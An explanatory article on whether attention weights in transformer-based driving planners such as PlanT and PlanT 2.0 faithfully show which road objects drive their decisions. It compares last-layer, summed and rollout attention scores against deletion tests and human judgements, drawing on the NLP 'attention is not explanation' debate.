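# Do the attention weights of learned driving planners show the objects that matter? Testing them against human judgements

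## What would it mean to validate an attention-based explanation of a driving planner?

A driving planner is the part of an automated vehicle that sets the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. It sits between perception, which turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, and control, which steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers used to write planners as sets of rules, and some still do. A learned planner is a model trained on data, usually to imitate an expert driver.

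A learned planner has no rule that someone could look up to find out why the vehicle braked. Many of these planners use a transformer, a neural network that computes numbers called attention weights as it runs. In a driving planner, these weights can correspond to individual cars and pedestrians. Researchers often draw the scene from above and highlight the heavily weighted objects. The picture looks like an account of what the planner considered, but whether it is one depends on what "considered" means and what evidence would count against that interpretation.

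### A junction with three other road users

Suppose the ego vehicle, the one the planner controls, is approaching a crossroads and will go straight on. A car ahead has passed the middle of the junction and is pulling away. A second car is coming from the side and will cross the ego vehicle's path. A cyclist is riding along the pavement. The scene adapts an example from *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, in which the attention weights highlighted the departing car but not the crossing one. The cyclist is not in the original example.

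*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) introduced an object-level planner for the driving simulator CARLA, meaning one that takes a list of objects instead of camera images. Six numbers describe each vehicle within 30 metres: two for position, two for size, one for heading and one for speed. The planner also receives the next stretches of the route and the state of the traffic light. This is much less detail than a driver would see. The planner returns four waypoints, which are the positions the ego vehicle should occupy at the next four time steps.

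Its successor, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), adds pedestrians, construction obstacles, emergency vehicles, stop signs, traffic lights and a coarse road map to the inputs, and extends the range to 100 metres ahead. It also splits the output into points along a path for steering and timed waypoints for speed.

An explanation drawn from the list can only include objects that are on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues include only moving pedestrians, so a person standing at the kerb has no entry and cannot receive weight. Roadside fences have no entry either, so no attention picture could have shown the fences that the planner repeatedly drove into in one type of scenario. For the junction, we assume that all three road users are on the list.

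### What an attention weight is

Inside the transformer every item on the list becomes a token, which is a vector of numbers. Attention is the step at which tokens exchange information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The model multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V are matrices of these vectors, with one row per token. The product QKᵀ gives the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing these scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps them from growing with dₖ. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ, and very large scores would leave the model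 with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1.

For example, suppose the token from which the planner computes its waypoints has scaled scores of 2 for the departing car, 1 for the crossing car and 0 for the cyclist. If we ignore the other tokens, the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is then 0.67 times the departing car's value vector, plus 0.24 times the crossing car's, plus 0.09 times the cyclist's.

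The weight therefore sets only each object's share in a mixture. The output also depends on what the value vectors contain and what the rest of the network does with the mixture. If the two cars had identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other would change nothing. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez note that a weight measures how strongly information from an object flows into an output token, not the object's causal effect on the output. PlanT 2.0 repeats the operation in eight layers with eight parallel "heads" each, so any pair of tokens has 64 such weights.

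People still read the weights as an explanation, for understandable reasons. The model already computes them, and they look like percentages. In an object-level planner they fall on nameable objects, whereas in a camera-based model they may fall on a patch of road or sky. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Renz and colleagues went further for driving, proposing that the weights can represent how relevant each object is. Researchers in language processing have disputed for years that attention weights explain a model's decisions.

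### Four meanings of "relevant"

The proposal by Renz and colleagues depends on what "relevant" means, but papers on driving use that word, along with "important" and "risky", for at least four different properties.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define an object's relevance by its effect on this particular planner. They delete one object from the list, run the planner again and compare the outputs. The object is relevant if its removal shifts the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They chose these thresholds because PlanT 2.0's output changes somewhat when the same objects are listed in a different order, and 99 per cent of those changes fall below the thresholds. The thresholds are fairly coarse, so an object whose only effect was to slow the vehicle by 5 kilometres per hour would count as irrelevant.

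Other studies examine what changes a human driver's behaviour. In *DROID*, Li, Chan and Chen (2021) look for the object that makes a driver stop or deviate, which they call subjective risk, as opposed to an estimate of the chance of collision. Their method, which follows the same logic as *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020), trains a model on video of real driving to predict whether the driver will stop or go. It then erases one road user at a time from the video and picks the one whose removal most favours "go". The method therefore measures the response of a model of drivers rather than that of an actual driver. The reference answers also partly build in closeness, a crude rule for relevance, because the dataset gave the category of object that caused each stop and annotators of the test frames marked the closest object in that category.

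Safety engineers tend to ask whether overlooking an object could lead to a collision. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) treats an object as irrelevant if it does not limit the ego vehicle's safe actions, even under worst-case assumptions about what the object does next. The paper develops this criterion for motorways, using German traffic law, and deliberately leaves the planner unspecified. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a looser rule, under which an object that is far away or pulling away fast is irrelevant because no collision with it is possible in the near future. In the junction scene, the looser rule treats the departing car as irrelevant, but a worst-case analysis may treat it as relevant because it could brake hard.

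The widest meaning covers whatever could become dangerous. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) count as important both objects that influence the ego vehicle now and those that "can potentially influence" it. They asked annotators to mark what they would watch out for if they had to take over the vehicle when the video stopped. Their method for estimating importance likewise tests what would happen if a vehicle suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes, as well as what would happen if it were removed.

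Applied to the junction, the four meanings give different answers. The entries below are judgements about an imagined scene, not measurements.

| An object is relevant if... | Departing car | Crossing car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| removing it changes this planner's output | depends on the planner | depends on the planner | depends on the planner |
| it makes a human driver stop or deviate | no | yes | only if the driver slows to leave room |
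| missing it could cause a collision | no, or yes in the worst case | yes | only if it can reach the road in time |
| it could become dangerous | yes, if it might stop suddenly | yes | yes |

The first row is open because only an experiment can fill it in. In the example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, the crossing car was relevant to PlanT 2.0 and the departing car was not. Another planner might have learned to adjust its speed to whatever is directly in front, and the departing car would then be the relevant one. So the complaint that attention "picked the wrong car" is ambiguous until someone says which row they mean.

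### True of the planner, or convincing to people

The four meanings can be divided more simply using two standard terms from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the plausibility of an explanation as how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Only the first row of the table concerns faithfulness. The other three describe what a driver responds to, or what a careful driver or safety engineer would want a vehicle to respond to.

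An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the planner brakes at the junction only because it has learned to follow the car in front. A picture that highlights the crossing car would satisfy almost any passenger, even though that car did not cause the braking. A picture that highlights the departing car in front would show the real cause but look like a mistake.

Some real planners behave in ways that make faithful explanations look odd. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed PlanT 2.0 behind a construction obstacle with oncoming traffic, where it should have waited, and manually rotated the ego vehicle in small steps. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. The expert that supplied the training data pulled out only when the road was clear, so the model had learned to treat its own angle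 as a sign that it could go. A faithful explanation of that decision would give the oncoming cars almost no importance, and most people would call the explanation wrong even though the fault is in the planner.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness, because people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is true of a model. If they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Human labels raise the same problem because they record what the model should have done. An explanation also has to work for wrong decisions, which are the ones people most want explained in driving.

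Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so each will fail on some input and be judged unfaithful. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. This suits driving well, where a method might be reliable on a straight road and poor at a junction.

### Three standards of comparison

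Anyone who wants to check an attention picture can hold it against the planner, against driving performance, or against people.

A test on the planner measures how its output changes when its input is changed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual form, called erasure. If an explanation ranks some part of the input highly, removing that part should change the decision, and removing a low-ranked part should not. This is awkward with camera images, because something has to replace the removed pixels, but in an object-level planner the experimenter deletes one entry from the list. Of the three standards, only this one bears directly on faithfulness, but it can miss objects that matter. If the crossing car and the cyclist were each enough to make the planner brake, removing either one alone would change nothing, and both would look irrelevant. The result also applies only to the planner tested,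 as Mori and colleagues point out about perturbation tests in general.

Renz and colleagues tested PlanT's attention using the expert that PlanT learned to imitate, a rule-based program that brakes for one vehicle at a time. They ran PlanT for a single step without letting it drive, ranked the surrounding vehicles by attention, and then let the expert drive while able to see only the top-ranked vehicle. The expert kept 96.82 per cent of its normal driving score with the vehicle PlanT ranked first, compared with 29.13 per cent with the nearest vehicle. In one of their examples, two nearer cars are speeding away and PlanT's attention is on a slower one behind them, which the ego vehicle would hit if it did not brake.

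That is good evidence that attention carries information about which vehicle matters for avoiding collisions, and that distance alone is a poor guide. It is weaker evidence about how PlanT plans, because the expert does the driving in this test and PlanT's output doesn't affect the score. The attention weights could rank the vehicles well while the waypoints depended on something else. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez make this objection and call the evaluation indirect. The test also rewards only one correct choice per moment, so it is of little use for scenes where two vehicles matter at once.

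Human judgement comes as gaze recordings, ratings of how hazardous a scene is, or labels on important objects. Gaze is the least direct of these, because drivers can look straight at something without noticing it and can notice things they never look at (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*). All three measure plausibility, which is whether the attention looks sensible to people. Even if attention closely matched human labels, the planner might still be responding to something else.

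### Who needs which

A developer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation and has little use for one that only looks right. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site even after they moved it to the opposite lane, and that it did not react at all when they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign. An explanation that highlighted "the construction site" would have seemed reasonable and hidden the defect.

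A crash investigator has the narrower question of whether the explanation holds for one particular decision. A good average over thousands of scenes does not settle that, so the investigator would want to rerun the planner on the recorded input with objects removed. The stakes resemble those in Jacovi and Goldberg's example from the courts, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. In such cases, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

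Passengers, by contrast, mostly need to know whether to trust the vehicle at this moment. A display that makes sense to them has some value, and may help even when it is untrue. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how it reached its answers. But the benefit lasts only as long as sensible displays accompany good decisions. A display that always highlighted the crossing car would reassure passengers even when the planner had not responded to the car and they ought to be worried.

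A regulator deciding which objects any vehicle must be able to detect needs a definition that does not depend on the planner, such as the worst-case definition from Mori and colleagues. Attention weights are therefore irrelevant to that decision. But if a manufacturer offers attention maps as evidence of how its vehicle makes decisions, the regulator should ask for tests on that planner, and for new tests whenever the manufacturer retrains it.

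## How are attention weights turned into a relevance score for each object?

The planner has 64 attention weights for every pair of tokens, so even a scene of 20 tokens produces 25,600 weights. Reducing these to one score per object requires choosing which weights to use and how to combine them. The first step is to find where in the network the planner's output comes from.

### PlanT: one row to read

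Renz and colleagues gave PlanT one token for each nearby vehicle and one for each upcoming stretch of route. Each token starts as six numbers. Five describe the same properties for vehicles and route stretches, and the other is a vehicle's speed or a stretch's place in the order, counting from the ego vehicle. The planner always receives two stretches, each as wide as the lane and at most 10 metres long. A learned linear layer converts the six numbers into a longer vector, and the planner adds a learned vector that marks the token as vehicle or route.

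One more token, called the CLS token, does not represent anything in the scene. The name is short for "classification" and comes from language models. The token starts out the same in every scene and gathers information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers. After the last layer, a small recurrent network uses it to produce the four waypoints one after another.

Every waypoint comes from the CLS token, so the obvious place to read attention is that token's row in the attention matrix. Each row belongs to a token that receives information, and each column to a token that supplies it. The entry in the CLS row and a car's column is the share of the CLS token's attention that goes to that car, in one head of one layer.

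Even this row omits the traffic light, whose state enters the computation only after the last attention layer. If PlanT stops for a red light, the weights still add up to 1 over the tokens, and some car will get the highest weight. Renz and colleagues also trained the model to predict each vehicle's position, heading, speed and size at the next time step from that vehicle's token. One car's token may therefore attend to another's because that helps to forecast the first car, whether or not the second car matters to the ego vehicle.

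### PlanT 2.0: many rows to read

PlanT 2.0 represents each traffic light or stop sign as a rectangle at the line where the vehicle must stop, so it can receive attention. Gerstenecker and colleagues also gave every class of object its own linear layer. Three tokens do not represent objects. One holds the route as 20 points a metre apart, and another holds the speed limit, which takes one of four values. The third is a single vector that an image network produces from a road map of the surrounding 64 by 64 metres, drawn with half-metre pixels. Attention weight on this map token cannot be assigned to any object or traced to a particular part of the road.

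The larger change for reading attention is that PlanT 2.0 replaces the CLS token with 28 output tokens, eight for waypoints a quarter of a second apart and 20 for points along the path a metre apart. A linear layer turns each token into a small two-dimensional step, and the planner adds up the steps to get the points. This design drove better, with a normalised driving score of 28.6 on CARLA's long validation routes, against 7.4 for a version that kept the original PlanT's output design. But each object's relevance score now has to come from many rows of attention weights instead of one.

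Lusvarghi and Gozalvez read 22 of the 28. They take the third and fourth waypoint tokens, because the distance between those two waypoints sets the planned speed, and all 20 path tokens, because these set the steering. The attention score of object o is then

score(o) = S(w3, o) + S(w4, o) + Σₚ S(p, o)

where S(y, o) is the combined weight from object o to output token y, and p runs over the path tokens.

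This choice is reasonable, but it favours steering. Every row carries the same total weight, so steering accounts for 20 of the 22 shares. A slow car straight ahead on a single-lane road may affect only the speed, yet it will still need weight in the path rows to score well. Keeping separate scores for speed and path would remove this bias, but each object would then have two scores. The use of the third waypoint is also open to dispute. If the planner adds up steps as Gerstenecker and colleagues describe, the gap between the third and fourth waypoints is just the step that comes from the fourth token.

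### Last layer, sum and rollout

In a planner with L layers and H heads, a(l, h, y, o) is the attention weight from object o to output token y in head h of layer l. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare three definitions of the combined weight S(y, o), each of which needs only one run of the planner.

The simplest averages the heads of the last layer and ignores the rest:

Last(y, o) = (1/H) Σₕ a(L, h, y, o)

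Its appeal is that the last layer sits closest to the output. Renz and colleagues instead added up everything in the CLS row:

Sum(y, o) = Σₗ Σₕ a(l, h, y, o)

The third definition, attention rollout, comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, who worked on language models. It starts from the skip connection, a part of the transformer that the other two scores leave out. A layer does not replace a token's vector with the attention mixture but adds the mixture to what was already there. If V is the matrix of token vectors and A the attention matrix, the new vectors are roughly V + AV, which equals (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Rollout therefore adds the identity to each layer's matrix, halves the result so that rows again add up to 1, and multiplies the layers together:

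M(l) = 0.5 A(l) + 0.5 I

Rollout = M(L) × M(L−1) × … × M(1)

Here A(l) is the average over the heads of layer l. A car's information may reach the output directly or pass through another car's token first. Rollout multiplies the shares along each route and adds the products. Some versions skip the halving, which scales every score by the same factor and does not change the ranking.

### A worked example

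In this example with invented numbers, a planner has two layers, one head per layer and three tokens: CLS, the departing car A and the crossing car B from the junction scene.

| Receiving token | from CLS | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Layer 1, A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Layer 1, B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last-layer scores are the values in the bottom row, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The sum adds the two CLS rows, which gives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for A and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 for B.

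For rollout, halving the matrices and adding half the identity turns the layer 1 rows into (0.6, 0.05, 0.35) for CLS, (0.05, 0.6, 0.35) for A and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) for B. The layer 2 CLS row becomes (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Multiplying that row into the layer 1 matrix gives

A: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.1875

B: 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.4325

The remaining 0.38 stays with CLS.

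| Score | Departing car A | Crossing car B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Sum | 0.6 | 1.0 | B |
| Rollout | 0.1875 | 0.4325 | B |

The two methods therefore give the objects at the junction different relevance scores from the same weights in the same run. The middle term in B's rollout score, 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, represents information about B that reached the output through A's token. The last-layer method attributes that information to A.

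Rollout gives nearly the same ratio between objects' scores as the plain sum when each layer changes its tokens only slightly. Using a factor of one half means assuming that a token keeps half of itself at each layer. B's rollout score is then 2.3 times A's, compared with 4.9 times if there were no skip connection. As the share that each token keeps approaches 1, the ratio falls towards 1.7, which is the ratio that the plain sum gives.

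These calculations can't show which ranking describes the planner correctly. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested the three scores by deleting objects. The last-layer score performed worst, and neither of the other two was consistently better than the other.

### What the weights leave out

One reason for caution is that tokens stop standing for single objects after the first layer. In the example, under rollout's assumptions, the token labelled A enters layer 2 with only 60 per cent of its content from A and 35 per cent from B. Abnar and Zuidema measured the consequence in a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. Over 2,000 sentences, they blanked out each word in turn and compared the change in the prediction with the attention scores. Weights from the final layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking, compared with 0.71 for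 rollout. Rollout's success evidently depends on the model and the task, because it hardly helped in a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences. There, all the attention scores had correlations below 0.15 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

Rollout also simplifies the model by weighting all heads equally and treating the whole transformer as a chain of linear mixtures. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that it overlooks the nonlinear processing inside the encoder and the layers that turn the final token into an output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout stays closer than gradient methods to the way the model routes information. That makes rollout a fair description of routing, but most people want an explanation of braking to cover more than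 routing.

The value vectors matter as well as the weights, and a large share of a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score each token by the length of its weighted contribution,

‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here α is the attention weight, x is the token's vector, and f(x) is the vector the head mixes in after applying its learned value and output matrices to x. If f(x) has length 1 for the departing car and 3 for the crossing car, multiplying these lengths by the last-layer weights of 0.5 and 0.3 gives contributions of 0.5 and 0.9, so the crossing car now ranks above the departing car.

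In the language model BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token still contributes little, because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69). Earlier researchers had suggested that BERT puts weight there when an attention head has nothing useful to collect. The weights in a driving planner must also add up to 1, even on a road that is empty except for one parked car, so a high weight on that car could mean equally little.

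The norm-based score takes little extra compute because it uses vectors from the same run of the model. However, it measures only one layer at a time. It also ignores direction, so two large contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel each other and still both score highly.

Attention weights are all positive, so they don't show whether a car raises or lowers the planned speed. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, show that rollout inherits this defect and can give high scores to contributions that should have cancelled out. They also note that rollout gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain. In PlanT, one CLS row feeds all four waypoints, so the same score is used to explain both why the vehicle braked and why it steered left.

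### Weighting by gradients

A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues combines gradients with relevance propagation, which starts at the output and distributes its value back through the layers, keeping the total constant. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the method's main drawback is that it needs access to the model's internals and careful tracking of values through every component.

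A simpler version followed from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For a chosen output y, it replaces each layer's averaged attention matrix with

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A holds the gradient of y with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The scores start from the identity, R = I, and each layer updates them by R ← R + ĀR. A head whose weights have no effect on y now drops out, whereas a plain average would count it in full.

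Chefer and colleagues designed this for classifiers, where y is the score of a category such as "dog" and the analyst wants to see positive evidence. With a planner, the same method can remove an object that matters. Suppose y is the planned speed, and the gradients on the two last-layer weights are +0.2 for the departing car and −4 for the crossing car. Multiplying by the weights gives +0.1 and −1.2. Setting negative values to zero then removes the crossing car, which makes the vehicle brake. The analyst has to use the negative of the speed as y or keep both signs. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* tests two variants of this kind on classifiers, one with the complete gradient and one with its absolute value.

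Gradient methods need a backward pass through the network for each output of interest, so speed and path would take at least two. For this reason, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez leave them out of their comparison, as better suited to analysis after the event than to use on the road. For an object-level planner, though, deleting objects one at a time is a strong alternative for analysis after the event. One run of PlanT took Renz and colleagues about 11 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so testing 20 objects this way would take under a quarter of a second. Deletion also shows what happens when an object is gone, whereas a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change in the weights. The main advantage of plain attention scores is that they need no extra computation while the vehicle is driving.

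### From image patches to objects

In a camera-based planner, a token is usually a patch of the image, not an object as assumed so far. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) work with CIL++, a planner that takes three 300 by 300 pixel images from cameras facing left, ahead and right. A convolutional network reduces each image to a coarse grid, and each grid cell becomes a token. CIL++ averages all the final tokens and computes steering and acceleration from the average. Because it has no CLS token whose row of attention weights could be used, Porres and colleagues average the attention matrix over heads and then over rows, which leaves one number per cell.

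The cells are large. A standard convolutional network of this type would produce about 10 by 10 cells per image, each about 30 pixels wide. Since each camera covers 60 degrees, one cell spans nearly six metres at a distance of 50 metres, or about three car widths, so a distant pedestrian shares a cell with whatever is nearby. The network also mixes information from each cell's surroundings into that cell before the first attention layer.

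Scoring objects requires laying bounding boxes over the grid and choosing a rule for turning the weights in each box into one score. Many such rules come from research on driver gaze, which also has to match a map to objects. *Where and What* (Rong, Kassautzki and colleagues, 2022) gives each object the highest value of a predicted gaze map inside its box and then applies a threshold. One could also add up the values in the box or average them, and the choice matters most when objects differ in size. Suppose a lorry covers 12 cells with a weight of 0.02 each, and a pedestrian covers one cell with a weight of 0.05. Adding up the weights ranks the lorry first, at 0.24 to 0.05, while the maximum and the average both rank the pedestrian first, at 0.05 to 0.02.

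Taking the maximum also fails when boxes overlap. If the pedestrian stands in front of the lorry, the cell with 0.05 lies inside both boxes, and the two objects get the same score. *Decoding Attention from Gaze* (2022) describes a way to break such ties for a single gaze point by picking the box with the highest detector confidence. That rule would favour a clearly visible lorry over a half-hidden pedestrian for reasons unrelated to attention. One variant assigns a point outside every box to the nearest box, so even a glance at empty road counts towards some object.

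Boxes also introduce errors. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) notes that the corners of a box often contain background, and that detectors struggle with small, distant or partly hidden objects, which are often the ones that matter for safety. An object without a box gets no score, even if its patch received a lot of weight. Tracing outlines instead of boxes removes some of the background, but it cannot divide a cell's weight between two objects that share the cell.

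Converting object scores to patches also loses detail. *DriveBLIP2* (2025) scores objects, then marks every patch that a significant object's box touches, even at a corner, so the marked area can be much wider than the object. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (2020) avoids the grid by having the driving model spread its attention over proposed rectangular regions. These regions match objects more closely than fixed patches do, but a region can still contain two road users, or none.

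## Does attention show which objects the planner itself responds to?

Only an experiment can show whether an object with a high attention score affects the planner. The experimenter changes the input, or the attention weights themselves, and checks whether the output changes as the scores predict. Researchers in language processing debated such experiments before driving researchers did, and many objections to the driving studies resemble ones raised in that earlier debate.

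### The dispute in language processing

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and replacing them with different weights should change the prediction. They tested models that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. None of the models was a transformer. In the main experiments, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors.

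To test for the first property, Jain and Wallace deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. They ranked the words by this change and compared the result with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was about 0.3 for film reviews, and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. Unimportant words can lower τ because their order is mostly noise. Still, on almost every dataset, the rankings from deletion and gradients agreed with each other better than either agreed with the attention ranking.

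The recurrent network seems to cause much of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple model that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so the weight on the vector for "waste" does not measure attention to that word alone. A transformer planner also mixes information between objects before its later layers compute their attention weights.

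"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing only the attention weights would change the model's prediction. It shuffled the weights 100 times per text, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. Medical records of diabetes were an exception. Moving weight away from a few words in them did change the prediction, probably because those words point strongly to the diagnosis.

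Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the rest. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards may be ones that no trained model would produce. The search also had a great deal of freedom, because it looked for new weights for each text separately, and the average film review has 179 words that the model must reduce to one number. Finding a second explanation also doesn't prove that the first is false.

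Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran their own experiments. In the simplest, they forced all the weights to be equal. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, hardly changed on news articles (0.964 to 0.960) but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They dropped the news datasets from the debate, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained the same model from eight random starting points and found that on some data the weights varied a lot between training runs, which makes it less surprising that a very different set of weights can be found.

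In a stricter version of the search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to match the old one's predictions while using different weights on every text. This succeeded, although the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the original model's weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model's F1 score was 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to weight words differently. The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task.

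The reply therefore did not refute the finding that attention and deletion agree only weakly. For driving, this finding matters more than the other half of the dispute, because deletion is easy to test in an object-level planner.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) shows why deletion results need careful reading. Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest weight at the attention layer and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. In their main type of model, neither removing this item nor removing a random one changed the predicted category for 84 to 90 per cent of the documents, depending on the dataset. They think this is partly due to repetition, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. They then removed items in order of either attention weight or gradient until the category changed. For ten of the 16 models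 that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Later results depend on the task and the model. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a finding that attention agrees with other importance measures when a task involves two texts but not when it involves one. It isn't obvious which case a planner resembles. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on that word in the instruction was nearly the same whether the model used the word (0.011) or avoided it (0.012). Some researchers still present attention as a partial explanation but support it with a deletion test, as *Explainable Statute Prediction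 via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does for sentences in legal cases.

### Attended regions that did not affect steering

Driving researchers had tried a removal test two years before this dispute. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer using video from a single front camera. Its convolutional part reduced each image to a 10-by-20 grid, and its recurrent part gave each cell an attention weight and predicted how sharply the car should turn.

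To find out which attended regions affected the prediction, they enlarged the attention map to the size of the image and scattered 500 points over it, more densely where attention was higher. They grouped the points into blobs with a clustering algorithm, then masked each blob in turn and dropped those whose masking had no effect on the prediction. This removed 62 per cent of the blobs in about seven hours of motorway and city driving, and 58 per cent in an hour of motorway driving.

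Kim and Canny did not regard this as a malfunction. They argue that the attention layer has to pass on every area that might matter, and the rest of the network determines how to use them. The layer therefore highlights trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. If they are right, an attention map is closer to a list of areas that might affect the driving than a list of those that do, and we should expect many false alarms even in a network that drives well.

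The percentages are rough. The paper's introduction describes masking as setting attention weights to zero, but the method section describes setting pixels to zero. Zeroing the weights blocks only what passes through the attention layer, whereas zeroing the pixels removes the content altogether and also changes neighbouring cells and the weights that the network computes. It also leaves a black patch on the road, and the network may react to the patch itself. This would make regions with no real influence look influential, so the true share of spurious blobs could be higher.

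According to the method section, the filter also measures a region's effect by how much accuracy drops when the region is masked. Masking a region that pulled the steering in the wrong direction would not lower accuracy, so the filter would discard that region even though it influenced the network. An engineer investigating a mistake would want that region to stay on the map.

The attention layer may not have mattered much. On the larger set of recordings, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.58 degrees for the same network without it. This test is similar to the comparison with equal attention weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend as a first step. Adding a similar attention layer to another driving network, ChauffeurNet, produced maps that *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) calls vague and of no help in interpreting the model.

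### PlanT's driving test

In Renz and colleagues' driving test, the rule-based expert sees only the vehicle that PlanT's attention ranks first. The Relative Filtered Driving Score is the expert's score in this test relative to its normal score. They compared PlanT with the nearest-vehicle rule and with PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same vehicles and route as an image drawn from above. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they erased one vehicle at a time from the image and ranked the vehicles by how far the planned waypoints moved.

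| The only vehicle the expert could see | Driving score, as a percentage of normal |
|---|---|
| Highest attention score in PlanT | 96.82 |
| Largest effect on PlanCNN when erased | 82.83 |
| Nearest to the ego vehicle | 29.13 |

The expert drives as usual if it is shown the vehicle it would have braked for, but otherwise it may drive into a car it cannot see. A score of almost 97 per cent means that PlanT's highest-ranked vehicle was nearly always good enough when the choice mattered.

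The score does not depend on PlanT's own output, so the test resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with the simpler text model. In that experiment, weights from one system were useful to another but did not show how the first system used them.

The test also does little to penalise false alarms. On an open road, where no vehicle requires braking, which one the expert sees makes no difference, so a planner could highlight an irrelevant car for most of a journey without losing points.

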